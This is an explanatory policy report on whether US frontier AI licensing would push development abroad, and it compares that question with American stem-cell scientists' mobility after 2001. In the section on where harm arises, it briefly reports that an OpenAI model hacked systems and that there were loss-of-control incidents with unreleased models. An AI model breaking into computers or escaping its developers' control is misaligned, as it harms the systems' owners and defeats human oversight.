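# Relocation of research and firms abroad in response to domestic technology restrictions

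## What it means for restricted research to move abroad

When a government restricts a technology, some of the people and firms working on it carry on in a country with looser rules, and competitors already abroad may take up projects that the restricting country gives up. Opponents of a restriction often argue that it will drive away the industry without removing the danger. Americans had this argument over embryonic stem cells after President George W. Bush limited federal funding for the research in 2001. They are having it again over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and over proposals to require the developers of such models to have a government licence.

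### Kinds of restriction and kinds of response

The effect of a restriction depends on its form. Withholding public money, as the stem-cell limits did, is usually the mildest form, since the work stays legal and anyone with other funds can continue it. A ban leaves people to choose between stopping and leaving. A licensing requirement falls between the two, because the work stays legal for those who get permission. The burden depends on how much the conditions cost to meet, how long applicants wait and how often the licensing body refuses. It can range from little more than paperwork, if everyone gets a licence, to a ban in practice, if no one can.

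Governments can also enforce existing laws more strictly. For example, an executive order on AI that President Trump signed in June 2026 requires the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing criminal statutes, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Such campaigns are hard to study because they have no clear starting date. Firms may react to a speech or a rival's indictment months before facing any charges themselves.

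Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, model the contest between governments and technology companies as a game in which a company can comply with a new rule, withdraw from the market, or evade the rule by moving an activity to a country with lighter rules while still hoping to supply customers in the country it left. Scientists have more options. A scientist who loses a grant can work within the limits, or drop the topic and change field. She can also move to another state or employer in the same country, which gets her away from a state law or a university's policy but not from a national ban. Or she can emigrate. If she and her colleagues drop the topic, they leave it to foreign rivals, who may or may not pursue it.

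Moving abroad may not be the most common response to restrictions, although it gets the most attention. Lancieri and colleagues judge evasion to be relatively rare, even among firms with digital products, partly because companies expect governments to respond by extending their rules across the border. Moving is also much harder for some companies than for others. A company that depends on large physical assets is subject to the police powers of the country where those assets are located, and customs officers can seize bulky goods at a port. Online gambling sites, by contrast, have long served customers in countries where gambling is illegal. The costs and legal barriers that keep an activity in place when rules tighten are called stickiness. It is hard to say how sticky frontier AI is, because the finished product travels as data but its makers need very large data centres.

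### Relocation, foreign substitution and leakage

In this report, relocation means that the same people or firm continue the restricted work in another country. Foreign substitution means that people or firms already abroad do more of the work because another country restricted it. Leakage is the share of a rule's intended risk reduction that relocation and foreign substitution together undo.

A country's share of world activity is not enough to establish all of these, though commentators often infer them from it alone. Suppose ten laboratories in the world, all the same size and equally dangerous, perform a certain hazardous experiment. Six are in a country called Home and four are elsewhere. Home then introduces a permit with safety conditions, and five years later its share of the laboratories has dropped from 60% to 50%. At least four different histories could have produced that drop.

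| What happened after the permit | Labs in Home | Labs abroad | Home's share | Relocation or substitution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Home laboratory moves abroad; the other five take the permit | 5 | 5 | 50% | Relocation |
| One Home laboratory drops the experiment, and a foreign institute opens a laboratory to take over the work; the other five take the permit | 5 | 5 | 50% | Foreign substitution |
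| All six take the permit; two laboratories open abroad that their founders had planned before the rule | 6 | 6 | 50% | Neither |
| Two Home laboratories drop the experiment and nobody replaces them; the other four take the permit | 4 | 4 | 50% | Neither |

Home's government wanted to reduce the danger from six laboratories. If one laboratory moved abroad or a foreign one replaced it, the government succeeded with five of the six, so leakage is one sixth. If the foreign laboratories would have started the work anyway, leakage is zero. Leakage is also zero if two laboratories dropped the experiment and nobody took it up. In that case, losing a third of its work in the field may hurt Home badly, but the danger has not moved elsewhere.

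A falling share does not prove relocation or foreign substitution, and it is not a reliable measure of leakage. A steady share does not rule any of these out, because a laboratory can keep its address in Home and send the hazardous experiments to its own branch overseas. A count of laboratories also does not measure how careful each one is. If the work is more dangerous where it ends up, leakage can exceed 100%, in which case the rule has made the world less safe.

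Better evidence comes from tracking named people or firms across the border and checking whether foreign growth began before or after the rule. Comparing the restricted field with an unrestricted neighbouring field in the same country also helps, because a general decline in funding or talent would affect both. A firm's announcement that it is thinking of leaving is weaker evidence, because such announcements are easy to make and the firm usually wants the rule changed.

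### Where the harm arises

A move abroad does not always bring the danger back to the country that imposed the rule. A car with bad brakes, for example, injures people where it is driven, so a country that bans the sale of such cars protects its own roads wherever the factory stands. This type of rule is a market access condition, which applies to anyone who sells into the country, wherever they developed the product. A manufacturer that moves abroad must still comply unless it gives up its customers in that country.

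Now take a laboratory that works with a contagious virus. The harm comes from the work itself, and if the virus escapes it can reach the restricting country whatever that country allows in its shops. A market access condition is useless here. (Some harm from development stays local, as when a factory poisons the river beside it. If that factory moves, the restricting country is safer and its neighbours are worse off.)

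Lancieri and colleagues describe a case in which a product was developed in one jurisdiction and used in others. Google scanned the volumes for Google Books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence in copyright law. Europeans could use the service, but Google avoided liability in Europe because the scanning, which might have broken European copyright law, took place elsewhere. This was not strictly relocation, since Google chose the site at the outset and moved nothing. But it shows that a rule about how a company makes a product can fail to cover a product that is freely available in the country that made the rule.

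AI can cause harm both when people use it and before it is released. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice harms its users, and a government can prevent that by keeping it off the market. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, gives an example of the earlier kind of risk, in which a rival state steals a newly trained model from a badly secured computing cluster. By 2026 American politicians were also pointing to harm from models that had escaped their developers' control. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported that members of Congress had responded to a hack by an OpenAI model with a bill to let the government shut such systems down. That September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories complained in a letter to Senate leaders that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control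 incidents with unreleased models (ARI, 2026). A government's refusal to approve such a model for sale would not stop it from breaking into that country's computers from abroad.

Market access conditions also leave a gap in controlling how models are used, because they govern only what people inside the country can buy. A criminal overseas can use a foreign model to attack an American hospital without access to the American market. The gap is widest for models whose developers publish them in full, since anyone can then download and modify them, as Smith notes of Meta's Llama models. Market access conditions therefore seem to protect a country well against harm to its own users but rather poorly against harm caused by users abroad.

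This bears on an older dispute over whether governments should regulate AI models or how people use them. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), supporters of use-based rules want developers to be free to experiment without burdensome licensing, while supporters of model-based rules would rather put the burden on developers than on users. Carnegie Endowment doubts that use-based rules are lighter. The distinction matters for relocation because a company subject to rules on development might train its next model abroad, while most people subject to rules on use intend to stay in the country.

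### What an AI licence would require

A licensing regime for frontier AI requires developers to get government permission before training or releasing certain models. Smith divides the development of such a model into three stages (assembling the hardware, training and deployment) and shows how a government could license each. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres, and OpenAI would need one to train a model in them and another before offering it to customers. A government could instead issue a single licence before work begins, with conditions the developer must meet throughout.

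Smith's proposed conditions mostly concern security and testing. Developers would have to guard the model against theft, including by their own staff, and measure its dangerous capabilities at regular intervals during training. To get a licence for release, they would have to show that the model behaves safely, and they would then monitor how people used it. In January 2024, Smith called the science of AI evaluation very much in its infancy, so such a licence would have rested on tests that nobody yet fully trusted.

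A developer can avoid a requirement for permission to train a model by training it in a foreign data centre, because the requirement depends on where training takes place. The exception is a law with extraterritorial reach, meaning that the government can enforce it on conduct outside its borders. A requirement for permission to release a model depends instead on where the customers are. If it covers every seller, it works as a market access condition, and a developer who moves abroad still has to apply.

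Smith mentions a hybrid in which a government could require a licence only for release but refuse it unless the developer had also trained the model safely. A company could then train anywhere but would have to meet American security standards to sell to American customers. The hybrid would not cover developers that never sell in the United States, and it would do little about models kept for internal use, which include those involved in the incidents with unreleased models.

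### Where US law stands in December 2026

American developers currently need neither permission. The main federal measure, the executive order of 2 June 2026, provides for a voluntary review before release. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency develop classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gave agencies until 1 August to design a framework for participating developers, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to plan for up to 30 days of government access before a launch. The order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for developing or distributing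 models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

A draft under negotiation in the Senate would go further. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophe, and would let the government block the release of models it judges unsafe. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. This is close to a licensing system, except that developers could release a model without prior approval unless the government objected. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee responsible, told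 them that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the November election and the new Congress in January.

House members have several rival plans. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) dates to 23 July. Its duties, which include independent audits and incident reports, increase with the size of the developer. Its licences are for the outside organisations that check developers, not for the models, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The bill's strongest power applies only in an emergency. It could be used by the Commerce Secretary to suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is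 Congress's Best*. This power covers training as well as release, unlike the reported Senate power.

The "kill switch" bill of the same week is narrower. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The newest plan is the SAFE AI Act, which three House members outlined on 19 November. The announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), lists mandatory safety frameworks, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Under the act, states could add stronger protections, whereas the Senate draft would override state AI laws. The sponsors are still taking comments on the bill's text.

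AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of these laws requires developers to get a licence. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the more demanding state proposals failed, while those close to existing industry practice became law.

Any of the federal bills that do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects support for heavier regulation among the new members but notes that their bills would have to survive the veto of a president who favours light regulation.

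## Three views of what a national AI rule loses to other countries

If Congress required frontier AI developers to get a licence, development abroad might undo some of the safety benefit. Commentators disagree about how much, and most of their arguments fit one of three views. The flight view is that strict rules drive developers to laxer countries, so the danger remains and the government that wrote the rules can no longer oversee it. The lock-in view is that frontier developers depend too heavily on American assets to leave, and that the government would stop them if they tried. The rivals view is that whether developers leave hardly matters, because foreign competitors, chiefly in China, will build dangerous models anyway.

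### The flight view

The flight view usually comes up as a passing warning in a debate about something else. Spelled out as strongly as possible, it has five premises:

1. A strict licence makes frontier AI slower, costlier or less certain to develop in the country that requires it.
2. At least one other country is able to host the work and will offer lighter rules to attract it.
3. Developers can move the work there for less than it would cost them to comply at home.
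4. The models they build there are about as dangerous as the ones they would have built at home without a licence, and the harm can cross borders.
5. The government they left cannot inspect or halt their work.

Conclusion: a strict national licence leaves most of the danger in place and costs the government its oversight of the people who produce it.

Governments have reasons to want a frontier developer. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, an essay addressed to America's allies, Anton Leicht points out that a country hosting a developer's data centres could threaten to switch them off, which would help it hold the developer to a contract for access to the newest models. The country could also tax some of the profits if AI shifts income from workers to companies. Leicht suggests attracting developers with looser copyright and data-protection rules for training, quick permits for data centres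 and competitive taxes. None of this involves lax safety rules, though a government that had won a developer this way might hesitate to impose strict ones.

*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* examines nine areas of policy and lists regulatory arbitrage, the exploitation of differences between countries' rules, as one of four reasons for states to govern AI together. The others are harm that crosses borders, governments' unequal capacity to regulate, and the need for national systems to work with one another.

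OpenAI has voiced a milder version of the worry. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that a federal framework should address frontier risks without "driving innovation overseas". The remark comes in a passage on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and Lehane wanted frontier safety rules to apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories. He did not say that any of these laboratories, including OpenAI, would leave. In the same article he urged Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements before it adjourned. He also noted that models, research and expertise move globally, and expected compatible international standards to be necessary. So someone can share the flight view's worry and still want strict national rules, provided that other countries adopt similar ones.

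OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes rules that would give developers little reason to move abroad. A federal centre would evaluate the most capable models before their public release and recommend safeguards, but it could not block a release. If the evaluators missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. At worst, a developer would face a short delay and a critical report. Licensing offers more protection because the government can refuse a licence, but that power also gives developers a stronger reason to leave.

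The flight view depends heavily on premise 3, and developers' own warnings are weak evidence for it. Premise 5 also looks too strong for a developer that moves abroad but still wants American customers, because a licence requirement that covered release would bind it too.

### The lock-in view

Anders Woodruff, in Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, argues in effect that premise 3 is false for frontier developers. (Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation.) Woodruff imagines a company that wants to escape the US government's control, perhaps because of restrictive regulation or perhaps because officials have abused their power. The argument runs:

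1. To escape, the company must take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property abroad. If it goes on renting American data centres, the government can enforce its rules through the companies that own them.
2. The government would notice. The move would take the coordinated effort of hundreds or thousands of staff, and far more chips than any smuggler has handled.
3. The president already has the legal power to block the transfer of chips, money and intellectual property, without a vote in Congress.
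4. The president would use that power, because most officials, legislators and voters would see the departure as a blow to national security.
5. A company that left these assets behind could not keep up with its American competitors.

Frontier developers will stay in the United States for the foreseeable future, and they cannot use the threat of leaving to bargain against regulation.

Woodruff expects officials to react as they would if the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin announced a move to Canada. Investors and other companies might follow, or the government would at least fear that they might. Woodruff distinguishes losing a frontier company from selling advanced chips abroad, which the present administration has been fairly relaxed about. Chip exports earn profits for American companies and make foreigners more reliant on American technology, while the loss of a frontier company does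 neither. A government can also restrict chip sales later, but it would struggle to bring a company back. Woodruff expects the president to block moves to allied countries too, since even a friendly government might use frontier AI against American interests.

Woodruff allows an exception to premise 5: a company already extremely far ahead of all the others might survive the loss of its American assets. Individual employees could probably leave with their savings, but Woodruff doubts that their knowledge would be enough to compete with the companies still in the United States.

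Leicht reaches a similar conclusion but emphasises economics more than state power. He wrote after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would declare Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a "supply chain risk", which would bar it from doing business with defence contractors. Some Europeans then suggested that Anthropic move to Europe. Leicht thinks they pictured a software company whose engineers could work as well in Paris as in San Francisco. He describes frontier developers instead as "fairly thin wrappers around available compute", and argues that no group of democracies could offer Anthropic comparable compute in time. Nor could they match American capital markets, where Anthropic was racing OpenAI to go public first. Anthropic also believed that the next year or two would be decisive, so it could not accept even a temporary setback. This matters for the flight view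 because it suggests that the developers who feel most hurried by competition are also the least able to move.

The two essays disagree about gradual moves. Leicht thinks American developers could shift a sizeable minority of their compute and business to allied democracies over time, and that this would be good for the world. He wants the host countries to present the shift as investment in American firms and to keep the US government informed. Woodruff expects a backlash even against a slow transfer of staff and data centres, and thinks a company would find it very hard to disentangle itself from American banks and cloud providers.

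For a licensing regime, gradual relocation may matter more than a dramatic exit. Leicht wants developers to have the option of creating some of their leading systems outside American jurisdiction, to protect them and their host countries from an erratic US government. But a developer could also use those data centres abroad to avoid a rule that applies only to training on American soil, without moving its headquarters. A company that keeps its headquarters, bank accounts and most of its chips in the United States is still within easy reach of American law, so this partial move would gain it little if Congress required American companies to get a licence wherever they train. The lock-in view therefore supports a licence that attaches to companies better than one that attaches to data centres.

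Premise 4 seems to me the least secure, since the president may choose not to use the powers in question.

Woodruff and Leicht both consider a company that leaves in defiance of the government. But a president who disliked a licensing law, perhaps one that Congress passed over a veto, might willingly let developers build and train abroad. The lock-in view is strongest when the officials who enforce the licence also want to keep the industry at home.

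### The rivals view

People who hold the rivals view can grant everything Woodruff says and still expect a national licence to achieve little. Their case has four premises:

1. Foreign developers, above all in China, are close to the frontier and can keep advancing without American help.
2. An American licence slows American developers but does not bind foreign ones.
3. Foreign models can harm Americans, who need advanced models of their own for defence.
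4. If developers under a hostile government took the lead, that government would gain a dangerous military and political advantage.

The conclusion is that even if every American developer stays, a strict licence removes little danger and may add some by helping rivals catch up or pull ahead.

OpenAI emphasized this case in its March 2025 submission to the White House, which was seeking advice on its AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025) listed among China's advantages an "ability to benefit from regulatory arbitrage being created by individual American states". Lehane meant that American states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so the laws burden the American side even if no company relocates. OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* makes the same complaint to the governor of California, adding that Chinese companies are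 unlikely to obey state laws and will benefit if inconsistent standards slow their American competitors.

In both documents OpenAI objected to a patchwork of state laws. A single federal licence would end the patchwork, but it would still restrict American developers more than Chinese ones. The company has since moved somewhat towards supporting regulation. In 2025 Lehane proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government, but by September 2026 he wanted mandatory national requirements.

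Some commentators outside the companies share the concern. *The global AI race*, a Brookings commentary published between Trump's election and his return to office, argued that existing statutes already covered many immediate problems and that overregulation threatened American leadership in innovation and security.

Premise 2 is true of only some rules. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* points out that the government can collect incident reports and clarify developers' liability without slowing American progress, while strong regulation of large training runs would slow it. A licence could contain both kinds of rule. It could also contain conditions that slow foreign rivals, such as the protections against theft in Smith's proposal, because a foreign laboratory that cannot steal an American model has to build its own.

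Leakage includes only the extra progress that rivals make because of a domestic rule. An American licensing requirement could cause such progress by giving Chinese laboratories customers, investors or staff they would otherwise have lacked. Progress they would have made anyway is a danger that the requirement would never have removed.

Danger from foreign developers can make the licence less worthwhile even when the licence did not cause it, depending on the type of harm. If the worry is that a terrorist will use a published model to design a pathogen, the licence helps only for the months until a foreign developer publishes one that is capable enough. The risk that developers will lose control of their models during testing is different, because each developer adds its own chance of an accident. If the licence makes American developers more careful, it reduces the total risk however many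 Chinese developers there are.

Opponents of a pause in AI development by one country reason in much the same way. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), American laboratories and policymakers feared that a unilateral slowdown would cede the frontier to China. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both slow down. On that description the objection is to slowing down alone, and the same people could support a joint slowdown. (They also had money at stake. Axios put the share of the stock market tied to AI at roughly 40%.)

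In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, states premise 3 carefully. He considers the need for defences against other AI systems the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Yet he calls racing forward at all costs absurd, and he wants widely mandated safety standards that developers must meet before they continue. His position shows that premise 3 alone does not establish the conclusion, because a licensed developer can also build the advanced models that the defence argument supports.

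### Abiri's reply to the rivals view

The fullest reply is *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) by Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law. Abiri coins the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He asks whether the sacrifice would deliver the security its supporters promise, leaving aside whether the race is real. He identifies three assumptions behind the belief and rejects them all.

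Supporters of giving up safeguards for speed assume that moving faster produces a durable lead. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread too quickly, and cites a sharp narrowing of the gap between American and Chinese models in just over a year. If a lead lasts only months, he argues, it makes no sense to give up lasting safeguards for it. Supporters also assume that regulation slows innovation substantially. Abiri answers that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and he draws on research into environmental regulation, where economists have generally found small effects on competitiveness. Finally, supporters assume that the country as a whole ends up safer. Abiri thinks it ends up more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, to biological weapons later, and eventually to AI systems that nobody can control. Since China and the United States can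 both use the same argument for speed, each country's attempt to get ahead leaves both less safe.

Abiri's point about rapid spread undermines the hope of a lasting American lead, but it also supports premise 1 of the rivals view, because foreign developers who catch up within months will soon be able to do whatever an American licence restrained. He has a better case against the final step, from "a licence removes little danger" to "we are safer without one", because a dangerous Chinese model does not make a careless American one any safer.

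The environmental evidence is less persuasive because carmakers had years to adapt to emissions standards, and a delay of a few months did them little harm. In frontier AI, a few months may be the whole lead. That lead could also become more valuable. Pachocki expects AI systems to do more and more of their own development, and in that case a developer slightly ahead might pull away before the others catch up. If so, Abiri underrates the value of speed, although such a race would also make an accident more harmful.

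### Where the views are compatible

Only the flight view and the lock-in view directly contradict each other, and they do so only about whole companies. Both could be right if established developers stay while individual researchers, start-ups and some training runs go abroad. Woodruff's concession about employees and Leicht's hopes for a gradual shift are both consistent with this.

The lock-in view and the rivals view are compatible. In its 2025 complaint, OpenAI assumes that American companies stay, since a state law can only burden a company within its reach. Someone who accepts both views would expect little relocation and would look for leakage where foreign competitors replace American companies. The flight view and the rivals view can also both be true, but the losses they describe overlap. An American developer that moves abroad and continues a project leaves less of a gap for a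 foreign competitor to fill, so adding separate estimates of the two losses would overstate the total.

International agreement would weaken both the flight view and the rivals view, because it would leave fewer lax countries to move to and fewer rivals free of the rules. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, describes one way to encourage it, an American-led forum proposed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The forum would set standards and make the technology available to the countries and companies that follow them. This seems more likely to win over countries that depend on American models than to win over China, which has its own. Lehane regards national legislation as the foundation for such a forum, so on his account a national rule may come before the agreement that would reduce its losses to other countries.

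### The points in dispute

The remaining disagreements come down to five questions:

1. How readily has restricted work moved before? The flight view predicts that scientists and firms left in significant numbers after earlier restrictions, and that they left because of the rules. If they mostly stayed, or if the ones who left had little to carry, the precedents favour the lock-in view.
2. What would an AI developer have to take along? Woodruff and Leicht think that it needs its chips and its investors as much as its staff. If a small group of researchers could rebuild a frontier model with compute rented abroad, their argument would lose much of its force.
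3. Can governments stop a developer from leaving, and would they? Legal powers settle only part of this. The answer also depends on whether the president of the day wants to use them, and on whether a slow move would provoke the same response as a sudden one.
4. Do rivals fill the gap? Chinese developers are making progress already, so the question is how much an American licence would add to it.
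5. How dangerous is the displaced work? A developer might become more reckless under a lax government, or it might have less compute and build weaker models. Foreign competitors may be more or less careful than the Americans they replace, and the type of harm matters as well, since some dangers need only one careless developer anywhere in the world.

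## Whether US stem-cell scientists left after 2001

Few American scientists seem to have emigrated because of the limits that President Bush placed on embryonic stem-cell research in August 2001, contrary to the flight view and to what many people in the field feared at the time. The evidence is better than for most restrictions, because researchers have since examined the scientists' job offers, changes of address and publications. American work in the field fell behind for several years but then largely recovered.

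### What the government restricted

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, so scientists hoped to use them to repair damaged tissue. James Thomson's team at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them from human embryos in 1998. Scientists normally destroy an embryo a few days old to obtain the cells, and many Americans objected to this. The cells multiply in the laboratory, and biologists call the population descended from one embryo a line.

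Congress had restricted federal funding for embryo research before Thomson's discovery. Every year since fiscal 1996 it has attached a rider, the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, to the budget of the department that oversees the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research. The rider bars federal money for creating human embryos for research and for research that destroys them. It does not apply to privately funded research, and Thomson derived his lines with funds from a company, Geron. In August 2000, under President Clinton, the NIH announced that it would fund work on lines derived with private money, and it invited applications. In April 2001 the Bush administration cancelled the meeting to review the applications.

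Bush announced his own policy on 9 August 2001. Federal grants could pay for research on stem-cell lines that already existed on that day, but not for deriving new lines or studying them. Scientists could still do both with private or state money. Bush said more than 60 lines would qualify. *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006) reports that only 21 did five years later, and that biologists had grown them all on mouse cells, which made them awkward to use in medicine. A laboratory with federal grants that also studied newer lines had to keep the two kinds of work physically separate.

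The 2001 policy was restrictive mainly by comparison with what scientists had expected from the Clinton guidelines. Before it, the government had made no grants for human embryonic stem-cell research. By 2005 it was spending about $24 million a year (Furman, Murray and Stern 2012, *Growing Stem Cells*), and private funders appear to have been spending a similar amount. President Obama lifted the limits in March 2009.

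### Pedersen's departure and the fear of an exodus

Roger Pedersen, the best-known emigrant, decided to leave before Bush announced his policy. In July 2001 Pedersen, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, said he would move to Cambridge, England, that September. Times Higher Education's *US fears brain drain to UK* (2001) reported that he wanted to continue his research "with public support" and had had to suspend privately funded work on campus in April. Britain's Medical Research Council arranged an accelerated grant for him under a scheme that offered leading foreign scientists up to £1 million. The council had also helped bring another stem-cell researcher from Harvard to Oxford, and said several more had approached it.

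Pedersen clearly relocated, but he was responding to uncertainty about what the government would do and to a generous offer. Two scientists and some enquiries also do not amount to an exodus. Levine looked at the question again six years later, in *State Stem Cell Policies and the Geographic Preferences* (2007), and could still cite only anecdotal reports that countries such as Britain, Singapore and China appealed to some American scientists.

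### What scientists said they might do

By then, Levine had collected the first systematic evidence, though it covered scientists' plans and job offers rather than actual moves. In autumn 2005 he surveyed stem-cell scientists at American universities and non-profit institutes and received 365 usable replies. A few months later he put similar questions to biomedical scientists in less contentious fields and received 1,029. Among principal investigators, the senior scientists who run laboratories, 34% of those in the stem-cell group thought they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21% of those in the other fields.

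State law seemed to affect whether scientists expected to leave. Among principal investigators of similar age and tenure status, Levine found that stem-cell scientists in states with restrictive laws rated their chance of leaving about 1.1 points higher on a ten-point scale. But when asked what would most influence a decision to move, 37% of principal investigators chose the strength of the collaborator network at the new institution, and only 15% chose state funding for stem-cell research. Collaborators also discourage moving, because a scientist who already has good ones gives them up by leaving.

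Levine's figures on job offers looked more alarming. They appeared in *Nature Biotechnology*, and California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) reprinted the main results. In the year before the survey, stem-cell principal investigators were 1.6 times as likely as their peers to have received any job offer and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad. Levine estimated that 12% of them had at least one domestic and one foreign offer, and were presumably considering whether to emigrate.

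These numbers show that foreign institutions wanted American stem-cell scientists, but they don't show that the scientists left. Universities compete for people in any fashionable new field, and a scientist can use a foreign offer to get better terms at home. The response rates were also low, at 35% for stem-cell scientists and 27% for the others, and people who were thinking of moving may have been more likely to respond.

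Personal ties also limit the choice of destination. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that permissive rules helped predict which countries stem-cell scientists preferred, but that among scientists in the United States, China appealed largely to members of the Chinese diaspora.

Surveys about other restrictions produce similarly high figures. In the Netherlands, *Policy driven changes in animal research practices* asked 271 scientists who worked with animals what they would do if their research were no longer allowed there. About 46% would consider moving themselves or their research, and another 23% said maybe. It is easy to say this in answer to a hypothetical question, but emigrating can mean giving up tenure, selling a house and finding work for a spouse.

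### What they did

Scientists list their institutions on their papers, so their moves between cities can be traced through MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical journals. Records for 1998 to 2008 allow a comparison between scientists who published on human embryonic stem cells and life scientists with no connection to stem cells. A scientist counts as having moved in a given year if their addresses from the two years before and the two years after are in different cities.

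Stem-cell scientists were no more mobile than other life scientists. A move to another city appears in about 22% of their yearly records, compared with 24% for the other group. Among those who moved, the share who went abroad was about the same in both groups over the whole period.

The exception is 2003, when the odds that a moving stem-cell scientist went abroad were about 42% higher than for other life scientists, after adjustment for age, productivity and home state. This could be a delayed response to Bush's policy, but the difference is significant only at the 10% level, and a table covering ten years is likely to contain one such result by chance. The 2003 difference is slightly larger, and significant at the 5% level, when the comparison is with a more similar group, scientists who worked on other kinds of stem cell. However, the same comparison shows a gap of similar size in the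 opposite direction in 1999, two years before the policy. There are evidently so few moves that the numbers vary considerably from year to year.

By 2006 the difference had reversed, and stem-cell scientists who moved were less likely than other life scientists to go abroad. There is also no sign that the best stem-cell scientists left. Among those who moved, the more productive ones were less likely to have gone abroad.

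This method misses anyone who abandoned the field before publishing in it, anyone who stopped publishing altogether, and students who chose to train in Britain or Singapore in the first place. But a large emigration of established scientists would have been hard to miss, and the records show at most a brief rise in emigration.

### California as an alternative to emigration

In November 2004 Californians voted by 59% to 41% for Proposition 71, which authorised the state to borrow $3 billion for stem-cell research over ten years. This was about $300 million a year, more than ten times federal spending on human embryonic stem cells at the time, although the state's money could also fund other stem-cell work. Opponents sued, and the state did not award its first grants, worth $12 million, until April 2006. New Jersey, Connecticut, Illinois and Maryland started smaller programmes.

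In Levine's 2005 survey, 91% of stem-cell scientists knew that California was trying to support their field. Among those who used or expected to use human embryonic stem cells, 89% put California among their three preferred states for research, compared with 47% of other biomedical scientists. About 34% of the job offers that stem-cell scientists received came from California, versus 11% for the comparison group, according to figures in California Stem Cell Report.

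MEDLINE records show that among stem-cell scientists who changed city, the share moving to California rose from about 5% in 2003 to 12% in 2006, then fell back towards 7%, the average for other life scientists. Those already in California also became less likely to leave. Proposition 71 may have drawn in people who would otherwise have emigrated, since moves abroad fell as moves to California rose, but this pattern alone does not establish that.

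The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Both figures are shares of the same group of movers, so a larger share for California leaves a smaller share for everywhere else, including other countries. California had also been unusually popular with stem-cell scientists in 2000, long before the vote, so part of the later rise may have been a return to normal. Capitol Weekly's *study sees stem cell gold rush* reported critics' view that the state would probably have led in stem-cell jobs without the proposition. Still, scientists who wanted to work on new lines could move to California without leaving the United States or learning another country's grant system, which must have made emigration less attractive.

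### The early shortfall in American research

Scientists can do less of the restricted work without moving abroad. To measure this, Furman and colleagues counted the papers that cited 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells, which came from a list the NIH compiled in 2001. They assigned each citing paper to the country of its corresponding author. For comparison, they used 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a method of switching genes off. That field also began growing quickly in 1998 after an American breakthrough, but it faced no political restrictions.

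Their method, difference-in-differences, measures how much the ratio of American to foreign citations changed after the policy, beyond any change in the same ratio in the comparison field. Suppose American and foreign laboratories each start with 100 citing papers a year per field. After the policy, each group publishes 300 a year on RNA interference, but on stem cells the American laboratories publish 180 and the foreign ones 300. The American shortfall is 40%, even though American output on stem cells has nearly doubled.

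The actual shortfall in American output was 51% in 2001 and 59% in 2002–2003, then narrowed to 29% in 2004–2007. By 2007, American output was statistically indistinguishable from foreign output. The August announcement came too late to explain such a large shortfall in 2001, since papers usually take six months to a year to appear. Furman and colleagues suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election had already discouraged people, much as it had Pedersen.

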